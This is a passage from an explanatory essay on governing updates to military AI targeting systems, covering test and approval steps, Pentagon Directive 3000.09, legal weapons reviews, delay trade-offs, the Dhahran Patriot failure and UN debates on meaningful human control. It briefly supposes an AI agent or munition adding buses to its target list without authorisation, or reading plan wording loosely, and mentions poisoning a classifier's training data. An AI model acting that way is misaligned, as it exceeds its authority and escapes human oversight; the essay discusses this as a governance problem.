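A similar problem arises with the shift towards design and policy that Annett and Giordano describe, in which human judgment "does not disappear". Every weapon has a designer, so if any earlier human choice were enough, every weapon would involve human judgment. Annett and Giordano partly avoid this problem by requiring involvement to be active, informed and sustained, which rules out relying on a signature from five years ago.

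Suppose an agent discovers that the valley's ordinary buses are carrying the ammunition and adds the buses to the target list overnight. Even if the new version passes every test, nobody with the authority has decided to treat vehicles full of passengers as targets. That objection would not arise if the agent had only taught the classifier to recognise military trucks under white tarpaulins, because the commander had already decided that the unit should look for those trucks.

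## Testing and approving a changed system

People usually run several checks before a unit relies on a revised system, whether an engineer or an AI agent proposed the revision. These checks take time, and different offices run them, each seeing only part of the evidence.

### From a proposed change to its release

A large armed force might divide the work as follows, although the names and order vary between countries. The programme office is the team that buys and maintains the system.

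| Step | Who decides | What they can know | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Supplier and programme office | Scores on stored data | Anything the stored data lacks |
| Operational tests | Independent testers, with a unit | How crews cope in realistic conditions | Rare failures |
| Security approval | A network security official | Where the code and data came from | Whether the model recognises trucks |
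| Legal weapons review | Military lawyers | The intended use and the test results | Behaviour outside the tests |
| Senior approval, for some weapons | Ministers or their deputies, and top officers | The purpose and the political risk | Everyday performance |
| Release | The programme office offers the version and a commander accepts it | The mission and local conditions | What changed inside the model |

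Regression tests check whether a new version still does what the old one did. On bare ground, the retrained valley classifier found 16 fewer trucks than the old one. That difference could mean that it missed 24 trucks the old one found and found eight the old one missed. Engineers who compared the versions frame by frame would see those 24 trucks, which might all be of one type.

Stored frames become less useful the more often engineers test on them. If an unsound version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and engineers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a system that developers keep adjusting for one setting can get worse in others, even ones that its training data covered. If the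 valley unit tuned its classifier every week to one road, the army could not assume that the classifier would work in the next valley.

Operational tests show whether people can use the new version. An easy way to start is a shadow run, in which the new version processes live video beside the old one and nobody acts on its output. Five days on the valley road would cover 5,000 vehicles, but only about ten ambulances if two use the road each day, so testers would still need stored or staged footage of ambulances.

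If an enemy poisoned the training data by letting the army's drones film trucks with blue stripes, a security check could easily miss it, because the model file would contain no malicious code and every frame would come from the army's own footage.

When the commander receives the new version, a short note on what has changed would help her more than an accuracy score. If she read that the new version finds many more trucks in snow but wrongly flags about a third of ambulances, she would know what to watch for and might keep using the old version near a hospital.

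### Directive 3000.09 on changed weapons

The valley classifier only flags vehicles for an analyst, so Directive 3000.09 may not cover it. The directive would apply if the army installed the classifier in a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it) and let the munition choose trucks to attack on its own.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) generally requires human judgment. It also requires that, after a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. The text does not mention machine learning, but retraining is plainly a change to the system.

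Testers must also look for new "operating states", which the directive defines as variables or vectors that reflect the system's status. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, as the Pentagon's chief operational tester directs. Changes to how the system moves between states may require operational testing of the whole system.

This approach suits conventional software. If engineers gave the munition a "return home" mode, testers would know they had a new state to examine. A retrained munition might have the same states as before (searching, tracking and attacking) but behave differently in all of them. The general rule on changes still covers retraining, but it leaves testers to decide how much testing is appropriate.

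The directive calls for revisions to be quick as well as careful. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and senior officials must verify before fielding that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in good time.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also review and approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval, so that the approval does not cover it.

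The glossary does not define "substantially differ". Suppose engineers retrain the munition to recognise trucks under white tarpaulins. The mission and targets are the same, but the environment has changed from summer to winter and the enemy has a new countermeasure. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this is maintenance or a new version that needs three signatures. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue more broadly that certification procedures designed for conventional systems offer little clarity on standards for AI. Outsiders cannot look to past decisions for guidance either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review process.

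Whether a weapon needs senior review depends partly on whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If an operator selected each truck, the munition would be semi-autonomous and exempt, even with the same retrained model. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The classification may soon matter more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

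The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules or the separate duty to conduct legal reviews. The directive does not require a person to approve every update, although other Pentagon rules may.

This text may soon change. In June 2026 the president ordered an update by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. The same order requires a review every year after that, as CSIS notes. Hegseth's January order on AI contracts implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick rewrite compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and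 operators to exercise judgment.

### When lawyers have to look again

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention software updates. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews includes existing weapons that are modified in a way that alters their function, and weapons that changed after passing a review. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of an intended "modification" and sets no minimum size for one.

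Lawyers need to know whether a change affects the facts behind their earlier opinion. Compressing the munition's video more efficiently probably wouldn't, as long as its detections stayed the same. Adding buses to its target list clearly would, because it would then attack vehicles that often carry civilians. Doubling its search area would barely change the software, but it might also require a new review if the lawyers had relied on a small area to keep civilians safe.

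Retraining falls between these cases, and frequent retraining makes the problem worse. Suppose the lawyers approved a version that wrongly flagged 5 percent of ambulances, and each weekly update raises that share by half a percentage point. Each update looks unimportant by itself, but after 26 weeks the munition would wrongly flag 18 percent. If engineers compared each version only with the one before, they might never send the system back to the lawyers. If they compared each version with the one the lawyers had reviewed, and any rise of more than 2 points required a new review, they would send it back in the fifth week.

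If lawyers reviewed every update, and each review took ten days while the unit released a version every week, a newer version would be out before they finished. They could instead approve limits within which their opinion still holds, such as the target types, the search area and the highest acceptable error rate for ambulances. Engineers could check most of these limits automatically, and the lawyers would review the system again when a version exceeded one. This would work only if the lawyers knew which facts mattered and the tests measured them reliably.

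### An invented targeting system

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether American acquisition rules tell a programme office when to retrain a model and when to approve it again. Lugo and Davis used a hypothetical programme called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The system had to run near the front with an unreliable network connection, so even the timing of updates needed planning.

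Lugo and Davis took this program through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They checked whether staff could tell from the rules what to plan, document and decide about data, testing, cybersecurity, lifecycle management and human oversight. They rated the guidance in each area Explicit, Partial or Absent. They also took an invented flight-planning program with no machine learning through the same process.

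Testing was rated Explicit for Targeting AI, but partly because of separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, which some programme offices might overlook. The other four areas were rated Partial. The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps are specific to machine learning rather than common to all software purchases.

Lifecycle management covers what happens after fielding, including monitoring, retraining and approving a changed model. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office supports continued testing, plans for returning to an earlier version, and performance standards that new versions must meet before deployment. Lugo and Davis rated that part of the guidance Explicit, but they rated lifecycle management Partial overall because they found no standard way to detect drift, no threshold for retraining and no clear trigger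 for sending a changed model back for approval.

They warn of "procedural flattening", in which staff treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. The procurement rules therefore have the same weakness that the undefined phrase creates in Directive 3000.09. Lugo and Davis recommend that each program's support plan state what would trigger retraining, a return to an earlier version or a new approval. For example, the valley unit might decide to retrain the classifier whenever a weekly audit showed that it was finding fewer than 70 percent of trucks.

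They also found no clear requirement to link each release to its data, training settings and model weights. If Targeting AI recommended an ambulance as a target, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a tampered model or a bug. Engineers might not know which earlier version was safe to restore. MeriTalk reports that since September 2026, Pentagon teams that use AI to develop software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test that software. This rule may help if it also covers retrained models, but it is unclear whether it does.

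One author made all the ratings because only he had direct experience of defence acquisition, and another expert might have rated some areas differently. The study also covers only the planning phase of an invented programme, under rules collected in November 2025. Some real programme offices may have written good triggers of their own. The study therefore supports the claim that the rules leave triggers to local staff, but it can't show how well staff handle them.

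### What a delay costs

Suppose the enemy changes its tactics every *T* days, and the army needs *d* days after each change to field a suitable revision. If *d* is less than *T*, the system is up to date for this share of the time:

(*T* − *d*) / *T*

If the enemy changes every 60 days, a system that takes 45 days to revise is up to date 25 percent of the time, and one that takes 7 days is up to date 88 percent of the time. If the revision takes 60 days or more, the system is never up to date.

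Approval is only part of the delay. Suppose the 45 days consist of 10 for collecting and labelling data, 2 for training, 5 for tests, 14 for security approval, 10 for legal review and 4 for distribution:

| Arrangement | Total days | Share of time up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Each step waits for the one before | 45 | 25% |
| Security and legal reviews run at the same time | 35 | 42% |
| Both offices have approved this type of change in advance | 21 | 65% |
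| Advance approval, with all the other work cut to a third | 7 | 88% |

Running the reviews side by side saves ten days without removing any checks. Even if the army abolished both reviews, the system would be out of date about a third of the time, and only faster data collection, testing and distribution could reduce that share further.

The formula assumes that the enemy changes tactics on a fixed schedule. A real enemy might instead change tactics because the new version works. If it needs *r* days to respond after each release, the system is up to date for a share *r* / (*r* + *d*) of the time. With *r* = 15, a 45-day revision still gives 25 percent, but a 7-day revision gives 68 percent instead of 88. Faster revision still helps, but by less, because the enemy also adapts more often.

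Whether a review is worth its delay depends on what it catches. Let *b* be the benefit lost per day of delay, *n* the number of days, *q* the chance that the review stops a harmful version, and *H* the harm that version would have done. The review is worthwhile when:

*qH* > *bn*

In the valley, the winter classifier finds about 27.5 more trucks a day than the old one. Running the security and legal reviews side by side adds 14 days, during which the old classifier misses about 385 trucks that the winter one would have found. If the reviews stop a harmful version one time in 20, they are worth keeping when that version would do more harm than missing 7,700 trucks. That much harm may be unlikely from software that only sends alerts to an analyst. Many people would accept the delay to stop a munition that attacks ambulances, although the formula doesn't show how to weigh those attacks against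 missed trucks.

The Pentagon has been pushing for speed. In January 2026 it issued three memoranda setting a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Under a separate memorandum on systems that stop enemy drones, approval authorities are to treat delay as an operational risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under the same memorandum, legal reviews of these systems should generally take no more than ten days after lawyers receive the necessary information. The services should not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk.

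Much of this is sensible, including the instruction to share completed legal reviews. But officials must document their reasons for refusing a request and send them to a central task force. The published summary mentions no similar duty for approvals, so a busy official may find it easier to approve. The summary also doesn't specify whether a retrained model counts as the same configuration.

### The late software at Dhahran

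On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. In a 1992 report, the US Congress's audit office traced the failure to the Patriot's clock.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact form in binary, so the computer rounded it, and the resulting error grew for as long as the system ran. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, enough to shift the radar's search for the Scud by almost 700 metres. The designers had expected Patriot batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

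On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing that the problem appeared after eight hours of continuous use. It released corrected software on 16 February, which did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

The case is good evidence that a late revision can lead to deaths, but weak evidence against requiring approval. The Army took five days to produce and release the correction and ten more to deliver it. Officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime, which removing the approval steps would not have eased.

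Restarting the computer was a simpler fix, since it reset the clock and took only a minute or two. On 21 February the Army warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long was too long. It could have radioed an order to restart every eight hours. People who approve revisions should therefore ask whether changing how crews use the system would help until the new software arrives.

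### Approving each change, a range of changes, or none until later

An army can require a person to approve each change, approve a range of changes in advance, or release changes immediately and review them afterwards. Individual approval works best for rare changes with serious consequences, because the reviewer has time to study each change. If the system is updated every night, the reviewer could easily start approving changes without studying them.

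The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves ranges of changes in advance for medical devices that contain AI. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can follow it to release those changes without a new application.

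A similar plan for the loitering munition might look like this:

| Proposed change | What the plan would require |
|---|---|
| More frames of listed truck types in new weather or camouflage | Release after passing the fixed tests |
| A version that flags more ambulances than the limit allows | No release |
| A lower threshold or a larger search area | A commander's approval, and a legal review if it exceeds the lawyers' limits |
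| Buses as targets | Senior approval and a new legal review |

The wording of such a plan would matter a great deal. If it allowed "new camouflage" without listing the vehicles, an engineer or an AI agent could classify an ammunition bus as a camouflaged truck and still comply with the plan.

The medical scheme would need changes before it could be used in war. An enemy may change its appearance to evade a system that has learned to find it, which a tumour does not do. A hospital also often learns the true diagnosis later, whereas the valley unit may never learn what was in most of the vehicles. A military plan should therefore expire after a set time, and should stop allowing releases if reliable labels are no longer available. It should also lapse when the mission changes, as it would after a ceasefire, because the changes were approved for a particular purpose.

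Reviewing a change after release is the fastest method, and it is reasonable if people can reverse any harm. Suppose the army released the ambulance-flagging version without a check, and two ambulances a day used the road. At an error rate of 35 percent, it would wrongly flag about five ambulances in a week. An analyst receiving the alerts would have five false alarms to report, but if the version controlled the munition, it might have attacked five ambulances before anyone reviewed it. As a compromise, the counter-drone memorandum allows interim or time-limited approvals when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk.

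An army could use all three approaches for one system. Software could correct fuel estimates and report the corrections later, retraining for known vehicles could follow a plan, and people could decide on new targets case by case. Someone would still have to sort the changes among the three approaches, and that person should not be the one who wants the quickest release.

### Who would hold the authority

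JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, addresses part of this problem. It covers systems throughout their lives and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Those officers also need staff who can examine changes to the systems.

The Pentagon has few people for such work. The division that helps manage education on the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, which are set out in a memo and are not binding.

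In September 2026, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project's leaders want to move acquisition decisions and funding closer to frontline units and let regional commanders choose their own mix of systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They say they will judge systems by competitions, exercises and combat, and won't declare them ready "on paper". Frontline units would probably notice a bad version sooner than an office in Washington. But combat is a poor test of whether a weapon spares civilians, because the unit may never find out whom it hit.

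The command's powers are not yet clear. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners must confer with Congress about acquisition powers by 31 December. The planners say that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has. A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with authority over operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

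A command that fielded and tested the munition could fix faults quickly, because the testers would work beside the crews. But its commander would be under pressure to pass a version his own units were waiting for. Directive 3000.09 currently gives the Pentagon's chief operational tester, who works outside those units, a say in how much testing a change needs. If the new command took over operational tests, it would be safer to leave that official with the power to stop a release.

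## How control over revisions relates to meaningful human control of weapons

Suppose the army fixes most of the winter classifier's trouble with ambulances and installs it in the loitering munition, which attacks trucks without human approval. Engineers retrained the model, independent testers checked it, lawyers reviewed it and a commander accepted it, so people controlled the revision throughout. But campaigners and diplomats who call for "meaningful human control" want people to control the use of force. They disagree about whether control over revisions contributes to that, or could even replace a person's decision about each attack.

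### From a campaign demand to a UN text

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group is named after the treaty article on legal reviews of weapons before they go into use. But it demanded such control over individual attacks, when weapons are being used.

UN talks on autonomous weapons began the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

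Many delegations could support meaningful human control as long as nobody had to define it, but once they began to draft rules, they had to decide when people exercise it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a campaigners' record of the talks, the chair asked whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target.

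The wording also changed. The experts' December 2025 working draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026, delegations were discussing "control and human judgment". The word "meaningful" had gone, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a side event that week on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Campaigners still use the full phrase. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

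### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions if these come from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

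- Tracking: The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: What the system does leads back to at least one person involved in its design or use. This person understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every strike. Someone who does may still fail to meet them, like the C-RAM operator who has barely enough time to press the button.

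Tracking depends on what the system would do if the commander's reasons were different. At 11:55 the munition attacks an ammunition truck, as the commander wants. At 12:05, after the noon ceasefire, it attacks another, although she no longer has a reason to. If nobody could have sent the munition word of a ceasefire, it wasn't responding to her reasons even at 11:55, when it happened to do what she wanted.

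People can restore tracking, because the system that has to respond can include the crew, the radio link and the engineers as well as the munition. If the crew hears about the ceasefire and calls the munition back, the system as a whole has responded to the change. Revision also lets the system respond, though more slowly, to reasons that the designers did not know about when they built the weapon.

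How well this works depends on how long it takes. If relevant changes happen at random, once every *m* days on average, the chance of at least one in a period of *t* days is:

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*)

With one relevant change every ten days, an invented figure, the results are:

| Arrangement | Time before people can act on a change | Chance of a change in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell in flight | 1 minute | 0.007% |
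| Munition that nobody can call back | 2 hours | 0.8% |
| Munition whose list of targets only a new release can alter | 7 days | 50% |

No weapon tracks perfectly, as Finland's delegate pointed out at the last session of the UN expert talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. She said that every weapon has a point of no return, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But on these figures, a slow revision process is a much bigger problem than a lost radio link, unless the commander stops using the munition until the new version arrives.

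The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. The commander may want the road closed while her government wants a truce to hold. If engineers revised a munition to suit the commander, it would track her reasons but not the government's.

Tracing can fail even if a dozen people have signed off on an update. Suppose only the engineer knows that the new version sometimes mistakes ambulances for trucks, and only the commander knows that a hospital has opened beside the road. Neither understands what the munition is likely to do near the hospital. If the engineer uses the release note to tell the commander about the weakness, the commander knows both facts, and the munition's actions can be traced to her.

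### Control before use and control at the strike

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks people should exercise control mainly at the design stage. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers or drones looking for a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat. They have to judge any white van they spot by cues such as its movements, the timing and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a person, they can in principle go into a model. He also thinks people should decide beforehand how to weigh missed threats against harm to civilians, as a matter of doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability, because an operator under stress can't make that choice consistently.

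A common objection is that war is too unpredictable for this. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, there is little reason to expect one person under extreme time pressure to do better.

Santoro would keep people in operations and have them watch for signs that the whole system is drifting or failing. He rejects the idea that overriding individual decisions can be the primary safeguard.

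His argument is strongest when the operator has no more information than the system, as in the situation he describes. That may be true of a ship's crew under missile attack, but the commander in the valley may have heard by radio about a ceasefire or a medical convoy. Operators also need several cases before they can see a pattern, so if they stop the munition after its third strange attack, it has already hit three vehicles.

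If Santoro is right, control over revisions matters even more, because each revision changes the design. An engineer who lowers the munition's threshold alters the balance of errors in every later attack, and no one approves individual strikes, which might have made up for a bad choice. Santoro concludes that the most important decisions in war come before deployment, but he doesn't explain who should make them again when the enemy adapts.

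In lifecycle accounts, control over design and revision supplements control in use. DiNapoli wants meaningful human control to guide the Pentagon's policy on AI in targeting, and thinks people should secure it by various means at different stages of development and use. Several delegates took a similar view in Geneva. Cameroon's delegate said that human control should not be limited to the moment of launch, and Britain's delegate warned that focusing on a single point in the lifecycle could leave out much of the governance that keeps operations lawful.

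Norway's delegate said that a judgment before launch is sometimes enough, but that Additional Protocol I also requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. They must then be able to make the weapon follow their new judgment. This condition separates this view from Santoro's.

The best reason to combine the two kinds of control is that people learn different things at different times. The engineer can find out what retraining did to the model, and the commander can find out who is on the road today. But the two kinds of control can also weaken each other. Suppose the munition would make 100 unlawful strikes a year without safeguards, and careful control over updates prevents 90 of them. A commander who considers each attack properly might stop five of the remaining ten. If the software's good record makes her complacent, she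 might stop only one.

The ICRC and many campaigners insist on human judgment about the particular attack. The ICRC told the talks that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This doesn't mean that somebody must approve every strike, though people often read it that way. A commander could launch a munition that selects which trucks to hit, provided she knew what it was likely to do on that particular road at that time. A test report alone would not be enough.

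The ICRC also wants limits that would apply regardless of testing. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. Under this rule, the army could not add buses to the munition's targets, however carefully it controlled the update.

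Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that a weapon's effects must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. A commander who understood last month's version of a munition well might know very little about this month's revision.

Pakistan's delegate gave perhaps the best argument against relying on approval in advance when he objected to a draft that let people exercise control "provided they determine" that an attack will be lawful. A state could fulfil its duty by making that determination in good faith, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards, so the determination would replace control. Attackers must also by law weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they expect, and nobody who approves an update in January can do that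 for an attack in June.

This view also has difficulties. Singapore's delegate pointed out that air defences may face threats only seconds away, leaving too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. It is also unclear what counts as one attack. If a munition searches ten square kilometres for two hours and hits five trucks, the commander might say that she considered the attack before launch, while a campaigner might count five attacks and say that she considered none of them. The ICRC and Norway want to limit how many targets a weapon may engage on its own, and Norway's delegate explained that people could then reauthorise it. Such a limit would narrow the disagreement, but Denmark welcomed the chair's proposal to delete it from the text.

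### An approved update and an unlawful strike

To compare these views, suppose the munition's latest update went through every check. The updated munition wrongly selects 5 percent of ambulances as targets, which is within the limit the lawyers accepted on condition that the commander checks for medical convoys before each launch. The release note explains both the weakness and the condition.

One morning, a hospital tells the brigade that an ambulance will use the valley road at two o'clock. The message stays in a staff officer's inbox. The commander launches the munition at half past one without asking about convoys, and it destroys the ambulance. Nobody decided to attack an ambulance or knew that this one was there.

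The strike is unlawful because the attackers failed to take a precaution that was easy to take. If they had checked properly and nobody could reasonably have known about the ambulance, the strike might have been a terrible mistake without breaking the law. As it is, several people and institutions bear some responsibility:

| Who | What they did | Ground for holding them responsible |
|---|---|---|
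| The state | Its armed forces carried out the strike | A state answers for the conduct of its forces and owes reparation for violations |
| The commander | Launched without checking for convoys | Negligence, since she knew about the weakness and the condition |
| The staff officer | Did not pass on the message | Negligence |
| The officials who set the limit | Accepted a 5 percent error rate | Their choice of an acceptable risk |
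| The officer who released the update | Followed the plan and disclosed the weakness | None, unless they ignored or hid another fault |

The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish, because that does not require finding a guilty individual. A criminal conviction would be much harder. War crimes generally require intent, although some courts have accepted recklessness, and the commander was probably only careless. She could still face military discipline.

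Philosophers have worried about cases where no individual is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can't fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does if they can neither predict nor control it. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) about autonomous weapons that commit what would otherwise be war crimes. The ambulance case doesn't create such a gap, because two people failed to do something they should have.

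A gap is more likely if the commander checks for convoys, the staff officer passes on every message, and the munition attacks an ambulance because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. It might then be inappropriate to blame any individual, as it is after some ordinary accidents. But people could still have a duty to explain what happened, compensate the victims and withdraw that version. If the munition had retrained itself overnight and not been tested, the gap would be smaller, because whoever chose to use an untested version could be blamed for that choice.

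Santoro's approach to accountability fits much of this case. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would extend those distinctions to the people who design, buy, test and deploy AI systems. An engineer who followed the procedures in good faith would bear a different kind of responsibility from one who ignored a known fault. But the operators he describes would probably not have prevented the strike, because a single ambulance would not have shown them a pattern.

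The 5 percent limit also shows that people can be responsible for a strike they never considered. Two ambulances use the road each day. If the munition detected both every day, it would wrongly select one about every ten days. The officials who set the limit did not foresee this particular ambulance, but they could have calculated that the munition would select one. They can defend the limit only if they had good reason to expect the commander's check to prevent most such strikes.

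Requiring a person to approve each target might have saved the ambulance, if its markings were visible and the commander had time to look. Approval is no guarantee, though, because senior commanders in the Iran war approved some strikes on targets whose records were marked as outdated.

The case favours the lifecycle view, with the demanding condition that at least one person responsible for the attack must know both what the current version gets wrong and what is happening on the ground. Careful control over the update gave the commander the first kind of knowledge but not the second, which was in the brigade's messages.

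### What the UN drafts say about changing a weapon

The December 2025 draft has separate clauses on changes a weapon makes to itself and changes people make to it. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". They should also review any modification that significantly affects the weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft also calls for human judgement and control across the weapon's lifecycle.

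These clauses set out what states "should" do, and they apply only to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The valley classifier only flags trucks, so the draft would not cover it even if it retrained itself every night.

Much of the later argument was about how large a change must be to require a review. According to a United Nations transcript of another meeting in the September session, Mexico's delegate shared Belgium's concerns about the word "substantial". Britain's delegate preferred "material", which she said was more familiar in legal reviews. Ukraine's delegate wanted to keep the clause on modified weapons separate from the one on new weapons, as a safeguard against misuse.

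The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he had used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" may help lawyers who already know the term from their work, but it doesn't settle whether a retrained model with the same targets and a slightly different error rate needs a review. The phrase "substantially differ" in Directive 3000.09 has the same problem.

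The clause on weapons that change themselves caused a deeper disagreement. The chair's text that week restricted such changes "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human". Israel proposed restricting only changes that would violate the law of war. Its delegate argued that lawful updates may take place within limits people have already set, without anyone taking part in real time. China's delegate objected that the clause could lead to constant human control and rule out reliable authorisation. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to keep an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters.

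Suppose the munition detects that buses are carrying ammunition and adds buses to its own target list. A bus full of ammunition can be a lawful target, so Israel's wording might allow this change without human authorisation, whereas the chair's wording would require a human to authorise it. The two proposals might treat a pre-approved retraining plan similarly if approving the plan counts as authorising each change within it. Israel's objection would be much weaker if the text explicitly stated that it does.

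Türkiye tried to protect some of this freedom. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate stated for the record that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". She gave navigation and self-protection as examples. Her wording covers a munition that changes course within its search area, but less clearly covers one that enlarges that area.

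The experts adopted their report by consensus that day. The chair later presented it to diplomats preparing for the treaty's review conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgment and includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

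### States that reject the phrase

Some opponents object to the phrase "meaningful human control" itself. In 2016, the US delegation told the UN talks that it did not capture the full range of human activity in developing, fielding and using weapons. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". This objection shares a premise with the lifecycle view, that people influence a weapon well before it fires.

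In 2026, Israel objected to the newer phrase "human judgment and control". Its delegate said that joining the two ideas could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon's operation, and that neither is a standalone rule of the law of war. Singapore's delegate worried about wording that seemed to require constant control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. Russia's delegate agreed that human control helps ensure that weapons comply with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

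Supporters of human control mostly deny that they want constant control. Norway, Pakistan and China all accepted wording that says they don't, although China's delegate called human control a core element. Much of the dispute is therefore about reading "human control" as constant control, which both sides reject. They still disagree about whether people must be able to act on a new judgment once a weapon is in use. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who carefully launches a munition but can't call it back has shown care without keeping that capacity.

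Word order matters too. Pakistan's delegate feared that "control and human judgment" could suggest that a machine might control itself. In reply to a similar concern, Britain's delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be necessary. In her sense of the word, an automatic test that rejects a bad update is a form of control. A campaigner might find the test useful but would not call it human control unless a person had chosen the pass mark and could overrule the result.

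### The November review conference

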